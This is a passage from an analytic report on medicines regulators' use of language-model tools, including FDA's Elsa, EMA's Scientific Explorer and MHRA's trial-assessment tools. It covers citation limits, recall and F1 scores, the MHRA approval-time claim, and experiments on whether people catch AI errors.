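Requiring citations doesn't prevent every unsupported statement. In tests by do Rosario and colleagues, retrieval products often gave an answer even when the documents didn't contain one. A model that has to cite a source for such an answer can cite a passage on the same topic, and the reader has to open the passage to see that it doesn't support the answer.

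A summary can also misstate a source that it cites correctly. If Elsa changes "day 43" to "day 4" but links to the correct row of the listing, a reviewer who takes the link as a sign of accuracy and doesn't open it will miss the error. AutoIND made errors of this kind while working from supplied study reports.

Citations don't protect against omission, because a missing sentence has no citation to check. A summary of the invented liver trial could have a correct citation for every sentence and still leave out the two Hy's law cases. Gizmodo, drawing on CNN's report, points out that the only way to know whether a one-paragraph summary of a 20-page paper has left out a warning sign is to read the paper.

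Walsh's claim was therefore too strong even in its narrower form. It would have been sound to advise employees to use document libraries and check the citations, but claiming that Elsa can't hallucinate gives them a reason to skip the check.

Walsh also said that FDA's reviewers are experts who notice when something is wrong, and that work passes through several of them before it leaves the agency. The invented guidance document partly supports him, since colleagues looked for it. But the search took time, and it was possible only because Elsa had named the document. A supervisor who reads a summary without the dossier has no such clue that a liver injury has been left out, and may be inclined to trust the machine's text.

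### Agents and a change of model

In December 2025 the FDA gave all employees access to "agentic" AI systems, which plan and carry out a task in several steps. An employee might ask an agent to find every liver-related event in a dossier, match the events with laboratory results, compare the rates between groups and draft a paragraph. The FDA listed premarket reviews, "review validation", safety monitoring after approval, inspections and meeting management among the uses. Use was optional. Employees also had two months to build agents for a competition in January.

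Errors can accumulate when an agent works through a chain of steps. If each of five steps is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chain is right only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). An error, such as dropping some patients in the second step, may also not be visible in the final paragraph. An agent can reduce the risk by checking its intermediate results or by stopping for a person to approve them. FDA wrote that its agents had "built-in guidelines", including human oversight, but *FDA in Flux* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, judged that the quality controls "remain murky".

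Three months later, FDA had to start replacing Claude, the model inside Elsa. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company and the Defense Department had fallen out over military uses of Claude. The following Monday, the health department cut off its employees' direct access to Claude, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Claude still worked inside Elsa that day, but a notice on an internal FDA website said Google's Gemini would become the main model.

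One FDA employee objected to the ban, telling NOTUS that there was "no substitute" for Claude in study reviews and regulatory writing and that reviewers had spent a year learning how to write instructions for it. The health department had not answered a question about how the ban would affect the FDA's work by the time Fierce Biotech published *HHS bans Claude AI tool*.

Chew and Yang explain that Elsa's developers had adjusted the software around the model to suit Claude. This software indexes documents, searches them and inserts the results into prepared instructions. After the switch to Gemini, an instruction that reliably made Claude quote exact sentences might produce paraphrases instead. Chew and Yang therefore argue that FDA should test the whole system again. In a second article, *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (2026), they found little public information about Deloitte's plans for such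 testing. They also warn that if FDA reviewed one application partly with each model, the agency's records could contain conflicting analyses, which a company might use to challenge the decision in court.

Chew and Yang work for a law firm and its consulting arm and write for drug companies, so they have reason to emphasize the risks. The change to Gemini may have made Elsa more accurate, but nobody outside the agency can tell without a test before and after it. Employees' experiences from 2025, good and bad, are now weak evidence of what errors Elsa makes.

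On 26 March a federal court paused the president's order. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, then restored Anthropic's products to its own services (GSA, 2026). FDA's move to Gemini appears to have gone ahead anyway, since Athni described it in May as already done.

### When employees no longer choose the documents

On 6 May 2026 FDA released Elsa 4.0 with a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO merges more than 40 databases, systems and portals where FDA's centres kept applications and other submissions. FDA began connecting it to Elsa so that employees could search the data without uploading files for each chat. Elsa 4.0 can also draft documents, analyse numbers, draw charts, run custom agents and convert scanned pages into searchable text. It can search web pages too, although FDA says it is "not connected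 to the internet", which suggests that it searches stored copies.

Previously, a reviewer with a question about liver injuries would upload a study report and ask Elsa about it. The reviewer knew exactly which document the answer came from. If HALO works like other retrieval systems, the reviewer now only types a question, and software chooses the passages from all the data that the reviewer has permission to see. An answer is therefore complete only if both the search and the model do their part:

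P(complete answer) = P(search finds everything relevant) × P(model reports everything relevant it receives)

If each probability is 95 percent, the answer is complete about 90 percent of the time. The reviewer can check the model's part by reading the passages the model received, but cannot easily tell whether the search missed a document.

Suppose a reviewer asks which earlier drugs in a class had Hy's law cases in their trials. The archive has applications for four such drugs, but one is a scan from the 1990s in which the software misread the word "bilirubin", so Elsa lists only three, each with a correct citation. The reviewer still learns far more than they would have without a search, because few people would read decades of old applications to answer a passing question. But they would be wrong to treat the list as complete, or to take an empty result as proof that no such case exists.

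The search could also return an outdated version of a document. If an applicant submits a table of liver tests and corrects it two months later, both versions belong in the agency's records. A reviewer uploading files by hand would normally pick the corrected one, but the software needs reliable dates and labels to do the same. These may be hard to reconcile across more than 40 systems that different centres ran in their own ways.

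Access restrictions create a similar ambiguity. Sridhar Mantha, then FDA's acting chief information officer, said that HALO's data was "compartmentalized and segmented by center", as Eglovitch reported in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (2026). This protects confidential information. But if a drug reviewer searches for problems with an injection device and finds nothing, there may be no problems, or the records may be in the device centre's data, which the search did not cover. For the reviewer to tell the difference, Elsa would have to show which data it had searched.

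The FDA says that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" when they use Elsa. Checking the inputs was easy when an employee had to choose and upload each file. Nobody can check everything in more than 40 merged sources, so in practice an employee can check the passages that Elsa cites and perhaps repeat the search with different words.

Athni warns that errors in a unified system can spread through the whole review. For example, if employees save Elsa's summaries in HALO, a later search might return a faulty summary as if it were a source document. A simple precaution would be to label all model-written text and exclude it from searches for evidence.

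HALO also raises a question about trade secrets. In *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), the law firm Hogan Lovells recalls asking whether Elsa would have to "forget" one company's application before working on another's. FDA says Elsa's models do not train on companies' data, so one company's secrets should not end up in the weights. But a search across applications needs no training, and it could show a reviewer a passage from a competitor's dossier, which the reviewer would have to keep out of any letter to the applicant. Reviewers already face this problem when they remember earlier applications, though they remember much less than a database holds.

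### What FDA has measured

FDA and other officials have released several figures on how many employees use Elsa or similar tools. Nextgov's *FDA launches updated AI and consolidated data platform* gives the most recent agency-wide figure.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 6,000 employees a week | Elsa, for any task (Walsh, to RAPS) |
| December 2025 | Over 70 percent of staff | Elsa, for any task (FDA) |
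| April 2026 | Over 90 percent of reviewers | Any AI tool (health secretary Kennedy, in Hogan Lovells) |
| May 2026 | Over 80 percent of staff, up from 1 percent in early 2025 | Any generative AI (Nextgov) |

Use of Elsa has clearly grown, but the figures measure different things, and only the first includes how often people used it. The 70 percent could include both someone who asked Elsa to tidy up one email in November and a reviewer who used it every day to summarise safety data.

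Elsa also appears to have been cheap to run. Its first four weeks cost $12,000, according to a leaked internal slide reported by Gizmodo. With 6,000 weekly users, that is about 50 cents per user per week. The figure presumably leaves out Deloitte's development work and employees' time.

The only published productivity figure is for public records requests. Tiffany Branch, an FDA official, said that the agency used AI to process these requests 85 percent more efficiently, according to Eglovitch. This could mean that an employee handles 1.85 times as many requests in an hour, or that each request takes 85 percent less time, so an employee handles 6.7 times as many. The figure is also weak evidence about drug reviews.

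No accuracy rate for Elsa has been published. Soon after the launch, Hugh Harvey, who runs a British medical software consultancy, asked online what testing the FDA had done and why it hadn't published the results. "The FDA expects industry to do these things, so why not them?" he wrote, in a comment quoted by PharmaVoice. BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* found no detailed account of how the agency would evaluate Elsa's answers. Nearly a year later, the law firm Hogan Lovells still considered it unclear to what extent Elsa invents citations or misrepresents findings.

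Outsiders don't know Elsa's error rate for any task, whether the change to Gemini raised or lowered it, or how often reviewers rely on Elsa's summaries without opening the source. FDA may well have tested Elsa internally, and it has received both complaints and praise from employees. The health department told NOTUS that Elsa had "markedly improved efficiencies" in its pilot. No published account connects an error by Elsa to a decision on a particular drug, but this is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because FDA hasn't described any routine for recording Elsa's part in a review.

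FDA has better material for testing Elsa's accuracy than anyone else. It holds the original applications for drugs such as troglitazone and bromfenac, whose trials showed early signs of liver damage. FDA could have Elsa summarise the safety data from these applications and from those for comparable drugs that proved safe, then count how many summaries mention the warning signs and how many raise false alarms. Testers would need to change the drugs' names and other identifying details, because any current model's training data includes accounts of the famous cases. FDA could repeat the test each time it changed the model.

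### The case for using it anyway

The FDA has good reasons to want such a tool. Dossiers are very long, and reviewers spend part of their time on chores such as finding a table, comparing two versions of a label or checking whether the agency has seen a similar problem before. Califf, who led the FDA under two earlier presidents and has criticised parts of the current programme, told NOTUS that doing tedious tasks would be a good use of AI. Reviewers could then spend more time with companies and checking submitted data for signs of fabrication.

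Searching old files is probably the strongest case for Elsa. Athni describes a reviewer evaluating a new surgical implant who needs earlier submissions, clearances of similar devices, trial results and reports of injuries. These used to sit in separate systems. A single search could bring them together and include scanned pages that nobody could search before. Mistakes also do less harm in a search than in a summary, because the reviewer then reads the documents it found.

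Other parts of the agency also have large volumes of routine work. FDA gets about 12,000 public records requests a year, and Branch said the number was growing by 20 percent annually. Walsh told RAPS that studies from Sentinel, FDA's system for monitoring the safety of products on the market, took at least three to four weeks, and that AI might eventually produce them in real time. If it did, doctors could learn of a harmful drug weeks earlier.

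Staff shortages make the saved hours more valuable. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, two months before Elsa's launch, and began rehiring some of them in May. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *FDA* (2026) that trouble recruiting, retaining and training employees had already weakened some of FDA's oversight before the 2025 reorganisation. FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

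The same shortages leave fewer people to check Elsa's work. If Elsa saves a reviewer ten hours on an application and the reviewer spends three of them reading the original listings, the review may be faster and safer. But the reviewer won't have time for that extra checking if the agency uses all ten hours to cover for a missing colleague. Athni adds that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may gradually lose the skill of judging it.

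### New leaders and a new name

Makary, Walsh and Mantha, who introduced Elsa, had all left by July 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at FDA, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of agency-wide AI projects had become unclear. This matters for accuracy because somebody has to decide when to test Elsa, who sees the results and which tasks it should stop doing if the results are bad.

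FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence, and permanent directors for its drug, biologics and tobacco centres, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The commissioner's job was still open in mid-November. Trump had nominated Heidi Overton in August, and she was awaiting Senate confirmation.

On 16 November FDA also stopped calling the technology artificial intelligence. A presidential order from September requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead (FDA, 2026). The new term applies to all official correspondence, public statements, reports and policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass human abilities, but FDA now uses the term for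 everything it used to call AI, including tools like Elsa. Elsa launched with a notice that it could make mistakes and that users should verify its answers, and that advice still applies. Both terms appear on FDA's website during the transition, so anyone looking for its policies, or for an eventual audit of Elsa, will need to search for both.

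## Search and checking tools at European and British regulators

FDA's Elsa searches, summarises and drafts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) have focused more on narrower tools that find a document or check a detail, while people do the writing. EMA has published accuracy scores for its main search tool, which FDA has not done for Elsa. The scores are high, but they don't measure how many relevant documents a search misses.

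### How Scientific Explorer finds a precedent

Before a company starts a large trial, it can ask EMA whether the planned design is acceptable, including details such as how often to test patients' livers. EMA replies in a scientific advice letter. An assessor drafting a new letter wants to know what EMA told companies in similar positions before, but the archive of past letters is too large to read through.

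EMA launched Scientific Explorer in March 2024 to search these letters. EMA's *Scientific Explorer* (2026), a list of frequently asked questions, describes three releases. The first covered advice on medicines for people, and the second covered advice on veterinary medicines. The third added European public assessment reports, in which EMA explains how it evaluated a medicine, but only those for initial marketing applications. An assessor may therefore have to look elsewhere to find out how EMA dealt with a liver problem discovered after approval.

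The tool works roughly as follows:

1. EMA puts a fixed set of tested questions, or prompts, to a language model about each document. The model comes from OpenAI and runs in EMA's own secure cloud environment.
2. The model takes its answers only from that document, and the software stores them by category.
3. An assessor's search covers the stored answers, the full text and the administrative records of each procedure.
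4. The assessor opens the documents that the search returns and reads them.

The model therefore writes its answers before anyone searches. Every assessor sees the same stored answers, so EMA can check a sample of them in advance, which is much harder with an assistant that writes a new answer to each question.

EMA trains people before they use the tool and strongly advises them to check the source documents. A short extract can easily leave out the conditions attached to advice. Suppose EMA accepted monthly liver tests instead of weekly ones because 3,000 people had already taken the drug without liver trouble. The stored answer might be "monthly liver tests acceptable", which would be poor advice for a drug that only 50 people have taken.

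### What an F1 score of 0.89 measures

To test the model, staff at EMA and the national agencies extracted the same information by hand from a set of documents and compared the results. They used two standard measures:

precision = correct items the model extracted ÷ all items the model extracted

recall = correct items the model extracted ÷ all items it should have extracted

Wrong items lower precision, and missed items lower recall. The F1 score combines the two:

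F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low. A model that extracts one correct item out of 100 and nothing else has perfect precision and a recall of 0.01. The ordinary average of the two would be about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

EMA reports F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.94. Suppose 40 letters in the archive discuss liver monitoring, and the model labels 36 letters as doing so, 34 of them correctly. Precision is 34/36, or 0.94, and recall is 34/40, or 0.85. F1 is 0.89, within EMA's range, but six relevant letters lack the label. An assessor who relied on the label would miss all six, and one of them might be the only letter in which EMA told a company to stop treatment at a lower enzyme level than usual.

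The two wrongly labelled letters do little harm, because the assessor opens them and moves on. F1 nevertheless treats the two kinds of error alike. If precision were 0.85 and recall 0.94, F1 would be the same, but the model would miss only about two of the 40 letters. EMA gives only the combined score, from which one can work out the lowest possible recall. Recall is lowest when precision is perfect:

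lowest recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.89 is possible with recall as low as 0.80, so the model could be missing up to a fifth of the items in its weakest category. With an F1 of 0.94, it could be missing up to about a ninth.

These figures are for the extraction step. A search can find more of the relevant letters than they suggest, because Scientific Explorer also searches the full text and may still find a letter without the right label. It can find fewer if an assessor filters on several labels at once. If three labels each have a recall of 0.85 and their errors are independent, only 61 percent of the relevant letters would pass all three filters. EMA also reworded the prompts where necessary to raise the F1 score. If it calculated the final scores on the documents it used for the rewording, they are probably somewhat too high.

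EMA could test the search directly with fairly little work. It could collect the precedents that assessors cited in procedures before March 2024, when they had to find them by other means, and count how many Scientific Explorer returns for the same questions. The older methods presumably missed many precedents too, so even a tool with a recall of 0.8 could be a clear improvement.

### REGULUS and a shared library of prompts

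Sweden's Medical Products Agency has gone further towards a general assistant. Since 2024 it has offered regulators across the EU a set of web-based tools called AI@MPA, which help assessors find relevant guidelines and public assessment reports. In 2025 it added REGULUS (Regulatory universal support), a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions, according to EMA's AI Observatory report for that year. Other agencies can use REGULUS too, but the report doesn't give the number that do, or an accuracy score like the one for Scientific Explorer.

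Sweden also added SCHEMA, which maps the chemical structures of small molecules so that assessors can apply safety data on known substances to new ones. These comparisons could give an early hint of liver damage, but drugs with similar structures can differ in safety. For example, troglitazone, a diabetes drug withdrawn in 2000, was much more dangerous to the liver than its close relatives rosiglitazone and pioglitazone.

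The national agencies' 61 proposed uses for AI came from workshops in 2025. For drafting, summarising and quality checks, the network plans a collection of validated prompts that all agencies can reuse, and a pilot "Prompt Community" where staff can learn from each other. For searching, it plans a group of AI assistants that cover different sources of information.

Testing prompts centrally makes sense because sensible-looking instructions can backfire, as the request to avoid inaccuracies did in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment. Assessors in a hurry might well write that instruction, and a library of tested prompts could help them avoid it. But the instruction's effect varied between models, so the network would have to repeat its tests whenever an agency changed its model. A flaw in a shared prompt would also affect every agency that used it, rather than just one assessor's work.

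The Observatory report also lists AI tools for regulatory assessment among the areas that need more EU research funding, including ways to validate models, explain their output and audit them. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU pharma regulators publish annual AI observatory report* (2026), takes this as an admission that standards have not kept pace with adoption. EMA was making a narrower point about research, but the law firm's reading is reasonable because agencies are already using tools without an agreed way to judge whether they are fit for assessment work.

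### The rules for regulators' own staff

EMA and the national agencies issued their guiding principles on language models in 2024, before most of these tools reached assessors. The principles ask staff to do four things:

- Take care over what they enter, since a dossier contains trade secrets and patient data that must not end up in a public chatbot.
- Think critically about the output and cross-check it.
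- Keep learning how to use the models well.
- Know whom to consult about a concern, and report problems.

Agencies should specify which uses they permit, train their staff and monitor the risks. This advice is sound, but it relies on individual assessors for most of the protection. "Cross-check the output" could mean opening one cited passage or rereading a 400-page summary, and an assessor with a deadline will tend to do the first.

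EMA's main AI page, *Artificial intelligence*, still lists guidance on the safe, responsible and effective use of language models. The page's update log, which starts in March 2026, records no new version of the principles, but it leaves out changes to linked documents. The main addition has been general AI training, which began across the network in early 2026. The trade press article *EMA identifies need to adapt frameworks, processes to accommodate AI* (Taylor, 2025) reported that the first Observatory report called for staff who could evaluate AI-driven assessments. EMA and FDA have agreed on a separate set of principles for using AI in developing medicines.

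### Machine-written answers from companies

EMA's 2025 report has an entry on companies that draft submissions with generative AI, which adds only technical documents and answers to queries to what was reported earlier. The report marks the entry as new, though the same list has a 2024 entry for draft regulatory documents. Both entries come from meetings where companies tell regulators about technology they are working on, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

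After Britain's MHRA inspects a company for compliance with good-practice (GXP) rules, which include those for manufacturing and clinical trials, the company has to explain how it will correct any faults the inspectors found. MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses*, a blog post from June 2026, describes AI-generated responses that cited MHRA guidance that doesn't exist. One response ran to more than 90 pages without addressing the faults.

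In another case, the fault affected patient safety, and the AI-generated response contained false information as well as nonexistent references. Reviewing and answering it took over 20 hours instead of about four, and delayed the correction of serious failures. MHRA doesn't say how many such responses it has received. These were replies to inspectors, not dossiers, but they show that invented references have reached a medicines regulator.

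Much of the extra work came from having to show that a piece of guidance did not exist. This requires searching everything the agency has ever issued, and MHRA did carry out a full analysis of its earlier guidance. A search tool with high recall would be very useful for this, but one that missed a tenth of the documents could lead an inspector to accuse a company of inventing guidance that actually exists.

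### Two British tools for trial applications

The MHRA assessed more than 5,000 applications and amendments for clinical trials in the year to March 2025. Most initial applications raise questions that the applicant must answer before the trial can start, and many of these questions recur. In 2024 the agency approached several AI suppliers but concluded that they did not understand its needs. It then chose the British firm Informed Solutions, which began by studying how assessors worked and what data they had. Staff of both organisations describe this in Biopharmaceutical Report (2025), an American statisticians' periodical. The partners developed two tools.

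The first, the GMP Compliance Checker, deals with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines to a consistent quality. Assessors used to look for the manufacturing details in an application and compare them by hand with several other sources. According to Reid and Gillibrand's January 2025 slides, *MHRA and Artificial Intelligence*, the tool instead extracts the key details from the submitted documents and retrieves matching information from other sources. It shows the assessor both, with a confidence rating for the match, and the assessor then decides.

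The second tool, the Knowledge Hub, uses past applications to show assessors which problems have come up often, so that they can warn applicants early. This should work well for routine faults, such as a trial plan that omits pregnancy tests, but it offers less help with new kinds of harm.

Both tools began as prototypes. Slides by Harrison, MHRA's chief technology officer, in *Accelerating the adoption of digital innovation across the NHS* label each a "proof of concept". When MHRA announced the tools in October 2025, it said the Checker verified documents in "seconds instead of hours" but gave no error rate.

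The most dangerous errors would be wrong matches with a high confidence rating, since assessors will spend their time on the low ones. Suppose a factory's certificate covers tablets and the trial drug is an injection. The name, address and certificate number all match, so a tool that compared only those would give a high rating. MHRA could test for this by running the Checker on old applications in which assessors had found manufacturing problems, and counting how many of those problems it rated as high-confidence matches. It could also test whether the ratings are accurate. For example, about 95 of every 100 matches rated 95 percent certain should be correct.

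### Did AI halve approval times?

The same announcement, MHRA's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms*, reported that the average time to approve a trial had fallen from 91 days to 41, and cited a new study of 4,617 applications. Computer Weekly ran the story as *AI halves clinical trial approval times* and said assessors had achieved the result by using AI.

The dates rule that out as an account of the study.

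| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | MHRA and the ethics committees pilot a joint review, with an average of 54 days instead of 91 |
| August to October 2023 | MHRA introduces an automatic dashboard, review according to risk, and a 14-day route for some low-risk trials |
| September 2023 to August 2024 | MHRA assesses the 4,617 applications in the study |
| January 2025 | MHRA is still turning its AI prototypes into working services |
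| June 2025 | The average is 41 days |
| October 2025 | MHRA writes that AI "is now being introduced" to support assessors |

MHRA assessed the last application in the study at least four months before January 2025, when the two tools were still being turned from prototypes into working services. The study therefore isn't evidence that the tools caused any of the improvement. It was designed to evaluate the new system of reviewing trials according to risk, and its main finding was that 99 percent of initial applications met the 30-day legal limit.

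The 91 and 41 days instead measure the time until the applicant has a joint decision from MHRA and an ethics committee. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* (2025) dates the two figures to 2018 and June 2025. *The Evolution of Digital Transformation to Support the UK Clinical Trials Regulation*, by MHRA staff Lee, Lam and colleagues, explains most of the difference. The two reviews used to happen one after the other. A pilot that began in 2018 ran them side by side for 100 applications, and the average fell to 54 days. That accounts for 37 of the 50 days saved, and it happened years before MHRA had a language model.

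Progress since then has not been steady. According to evidence given to a UK Parliament committee, MHRA fell behind because of Covid work, budget cuts and the loss of work-sharing with European agencies. By 2023 it had a large backlog. UKPOL's *MHRA Celebrates Faster Trial Approvals and Seeks Input on Real-World Data Use* summarises an earlier announcement that gave the average trial approval time as 40 days, down from 150. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point, and a comparison with the backlog period would make any tool introduced afterwards look good.

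AI could have contributed slightly to the June 2025 figure. MHRA had given some staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant by January 2025, and prototypes may have saved a few assessors some time. But a manufacturing check that took hours could not account for many days, unless applications were mainly waiting for that check.

Computer Weekly also called the research the first national study of British trials. That description applies to Manfrin's *Analysis of 4616 clinical trial initial submissions* (2025), which covers February 2019 to October 2023. The confusion is understandable because the two studies share a lead author and their application counts differ by one. MHRA itself encouraged the larger mistake by putting AI first in its title.

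A fair test would randomly assign incoming applications to assessors with and without the tools, then compare the hours they worked and the problems they found. Comparing yearly averages will become even less informative because, since April 2026, applicants have had up to 60 days to answer MHRA's questions instead of 14. The average could therefore rise even if the tools save assessors a great deal of work.

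### Pointing to a source or writing the assessment

The European and British tools differ in how much of the assessor's reading they replace, and therefore in which errors are easiest to miss.

| Tool | What the assessor receives | Error that is hardest to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Explorer | A list of documents, with extracts | A relevant document that is not on the list |
| Knowledge Hub | Problems common in past applications | A problem that is new or rare |
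| GMP Compliance Checker | Matched details and a confidence rating | A wrong match with a high rating |
| REGULUS | An answer in prose | A missing fact or condition |

In the example with 40 relevant letters, Scientific Explorer would offer the assessor 36 letters, 34 of them relevant. A tool that summarised the same 36 in a paragraph would miss the same six relevant letters, and could also draw on the two irrelevant ones or leave out the most unusual of the 34. The assessor could not easily notice any of these faults, because the paragraph would look equally complete with or without them.

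A written summary saves much more time. Reading 36 letters at five minutes each takes three hours, while reading a paragraph takes a minute. This helps when the question is minor, such as which form a company should use, but for a question about liver safety, reading the letters is a large part of the assessment.

The boundary in the table is less firm in practice, because people can treat a search tool's results as answers. An assessor who reads only the extracts in Scientific Explorer is relying on a model's summary, regardless of EMA's instructions. Similarly, a high rating from the Checker serves as a conclusion if nobody opens the certificate. Regulators could measure how often this happens by recording whether assessors open the source before deciding, which most search software can do.

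MHRA is bringing AI closer to the assessment itself, with £1,000,000 to pilot AI-assisted tools for scientific advice, trial assessments and licensing decisions. It says that experts will still make the final decisions. Its strategy for 2030 also includes using AI to identify safety problems earlier, as Marshall (2026) reports in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*. Such tools would need to be tested on old applications with known safety signals, as FDA could test Elsa, because an F1 score for extracted facts would not be enough to approve them.

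## Experiments on whether people catch a model's errors

FDA, EMA and MHRA all leave the final decision to a person. This protects patients only if the person notices when the model is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on models that look for security flaws in software, describes two forms of automation bias: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the machine did not flag. In a safety review, a person might copy a wrong date from a model's summary, or never look for liver injuries because the summary doesn't mention any.

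### Doctors who received faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

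Physicians given the unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1 percent with the faulty advice.

These averages understate the harm from one wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases came with sound advice in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap came from the other three, where wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points per case. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

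The trial doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. It also had no group working without AI, so the physicians who got faulty advice might have done no better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that compared 223 health professionals' performance with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

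People also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was presented as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A supervisor who trusts a capable colleague's draft therefore runs a similar risk to one who trusts a model's.

### Colonoscopists after three months with AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in a Lancet journal, examined whether doctors get worse at working without AI after getting used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

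The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*, Budzyń and colleagues concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. The caution is appropriate because the study is observational, the two periods had different patients, and something other than AI may have changed between them.

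A later study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The study recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
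|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.95 times the odds before, with a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.1. The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian data make a loss that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. However, the studies counted different kinds of growths, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

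Athni's worry that FDA reviewers could lose the skill of evaluating evidence is reasonable. Both studies concern spotting shapes on a video, which is very different from judging a dossier, so they provide little evidence about it. FDA could check by having some reviewers evaluate part of an old application each year without Elsa and comparing their results over time.

### Checking a draft against its source

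An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) was closer to reviewing a machine-written text. Twenty American primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

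Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients. One message described a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft treated it as a stomach bug. Only five doctors noticed the error. Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and 90 percent said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. The sample was small, and the doctors may have taken less care than usual because the patients weren't real. But the drafts were short and the doctors could compare them with the patient's message, which probably made errors easier to catch.

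For numbers in company documents, the best evidence comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, they asked whether a figure shown above it, supposedly from an AI, was correct. They had written the figures themselves to control the errors. The rules for a correct answer were at the bottom of the screen.

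| Error in the figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the table, but for the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke one of the rules | 31% |

Participants chose between "correct" and "incorrect", so random guessing would have caught half of the rule-breaking figures. They did worse because those figures looked right. Each number was in the table, and only someone who understood the rule could see that it was the wrong one to report. AutoIND made this kind of error when it assigned a "no observed adverse effect level" to laboratory studies that cannot have one. A checker who only compares numbers with their source could easily approve it. A toxicologist has a much better chance of catching such errors than a crowdworker, so the low figure shouldn't be applied directly to experts.

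Beck and colleagues also tried to change how carefully people checked. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Requiring people to type in the right value for each figure they rejected made them reject fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. A company could therefore let checkers flag a doubtful sentence without having to rewrite it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

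None of these experiments tested a drug regulator's reviewers, or anyone checking a document as long as a dossier. The closest to a regulator's work is *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), in which a model checked details in 200 applications for public money. About 76 percent of the model's checks needed no further work by a person, but this figure doesn't show whether officials would have noticed its mistakes in ordinary use. *From authoring to editing* criticizes evaluations of AI-written medical notes for recording how much time doctors save but not whether they catch the errors.

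### Why errors get past a careful person

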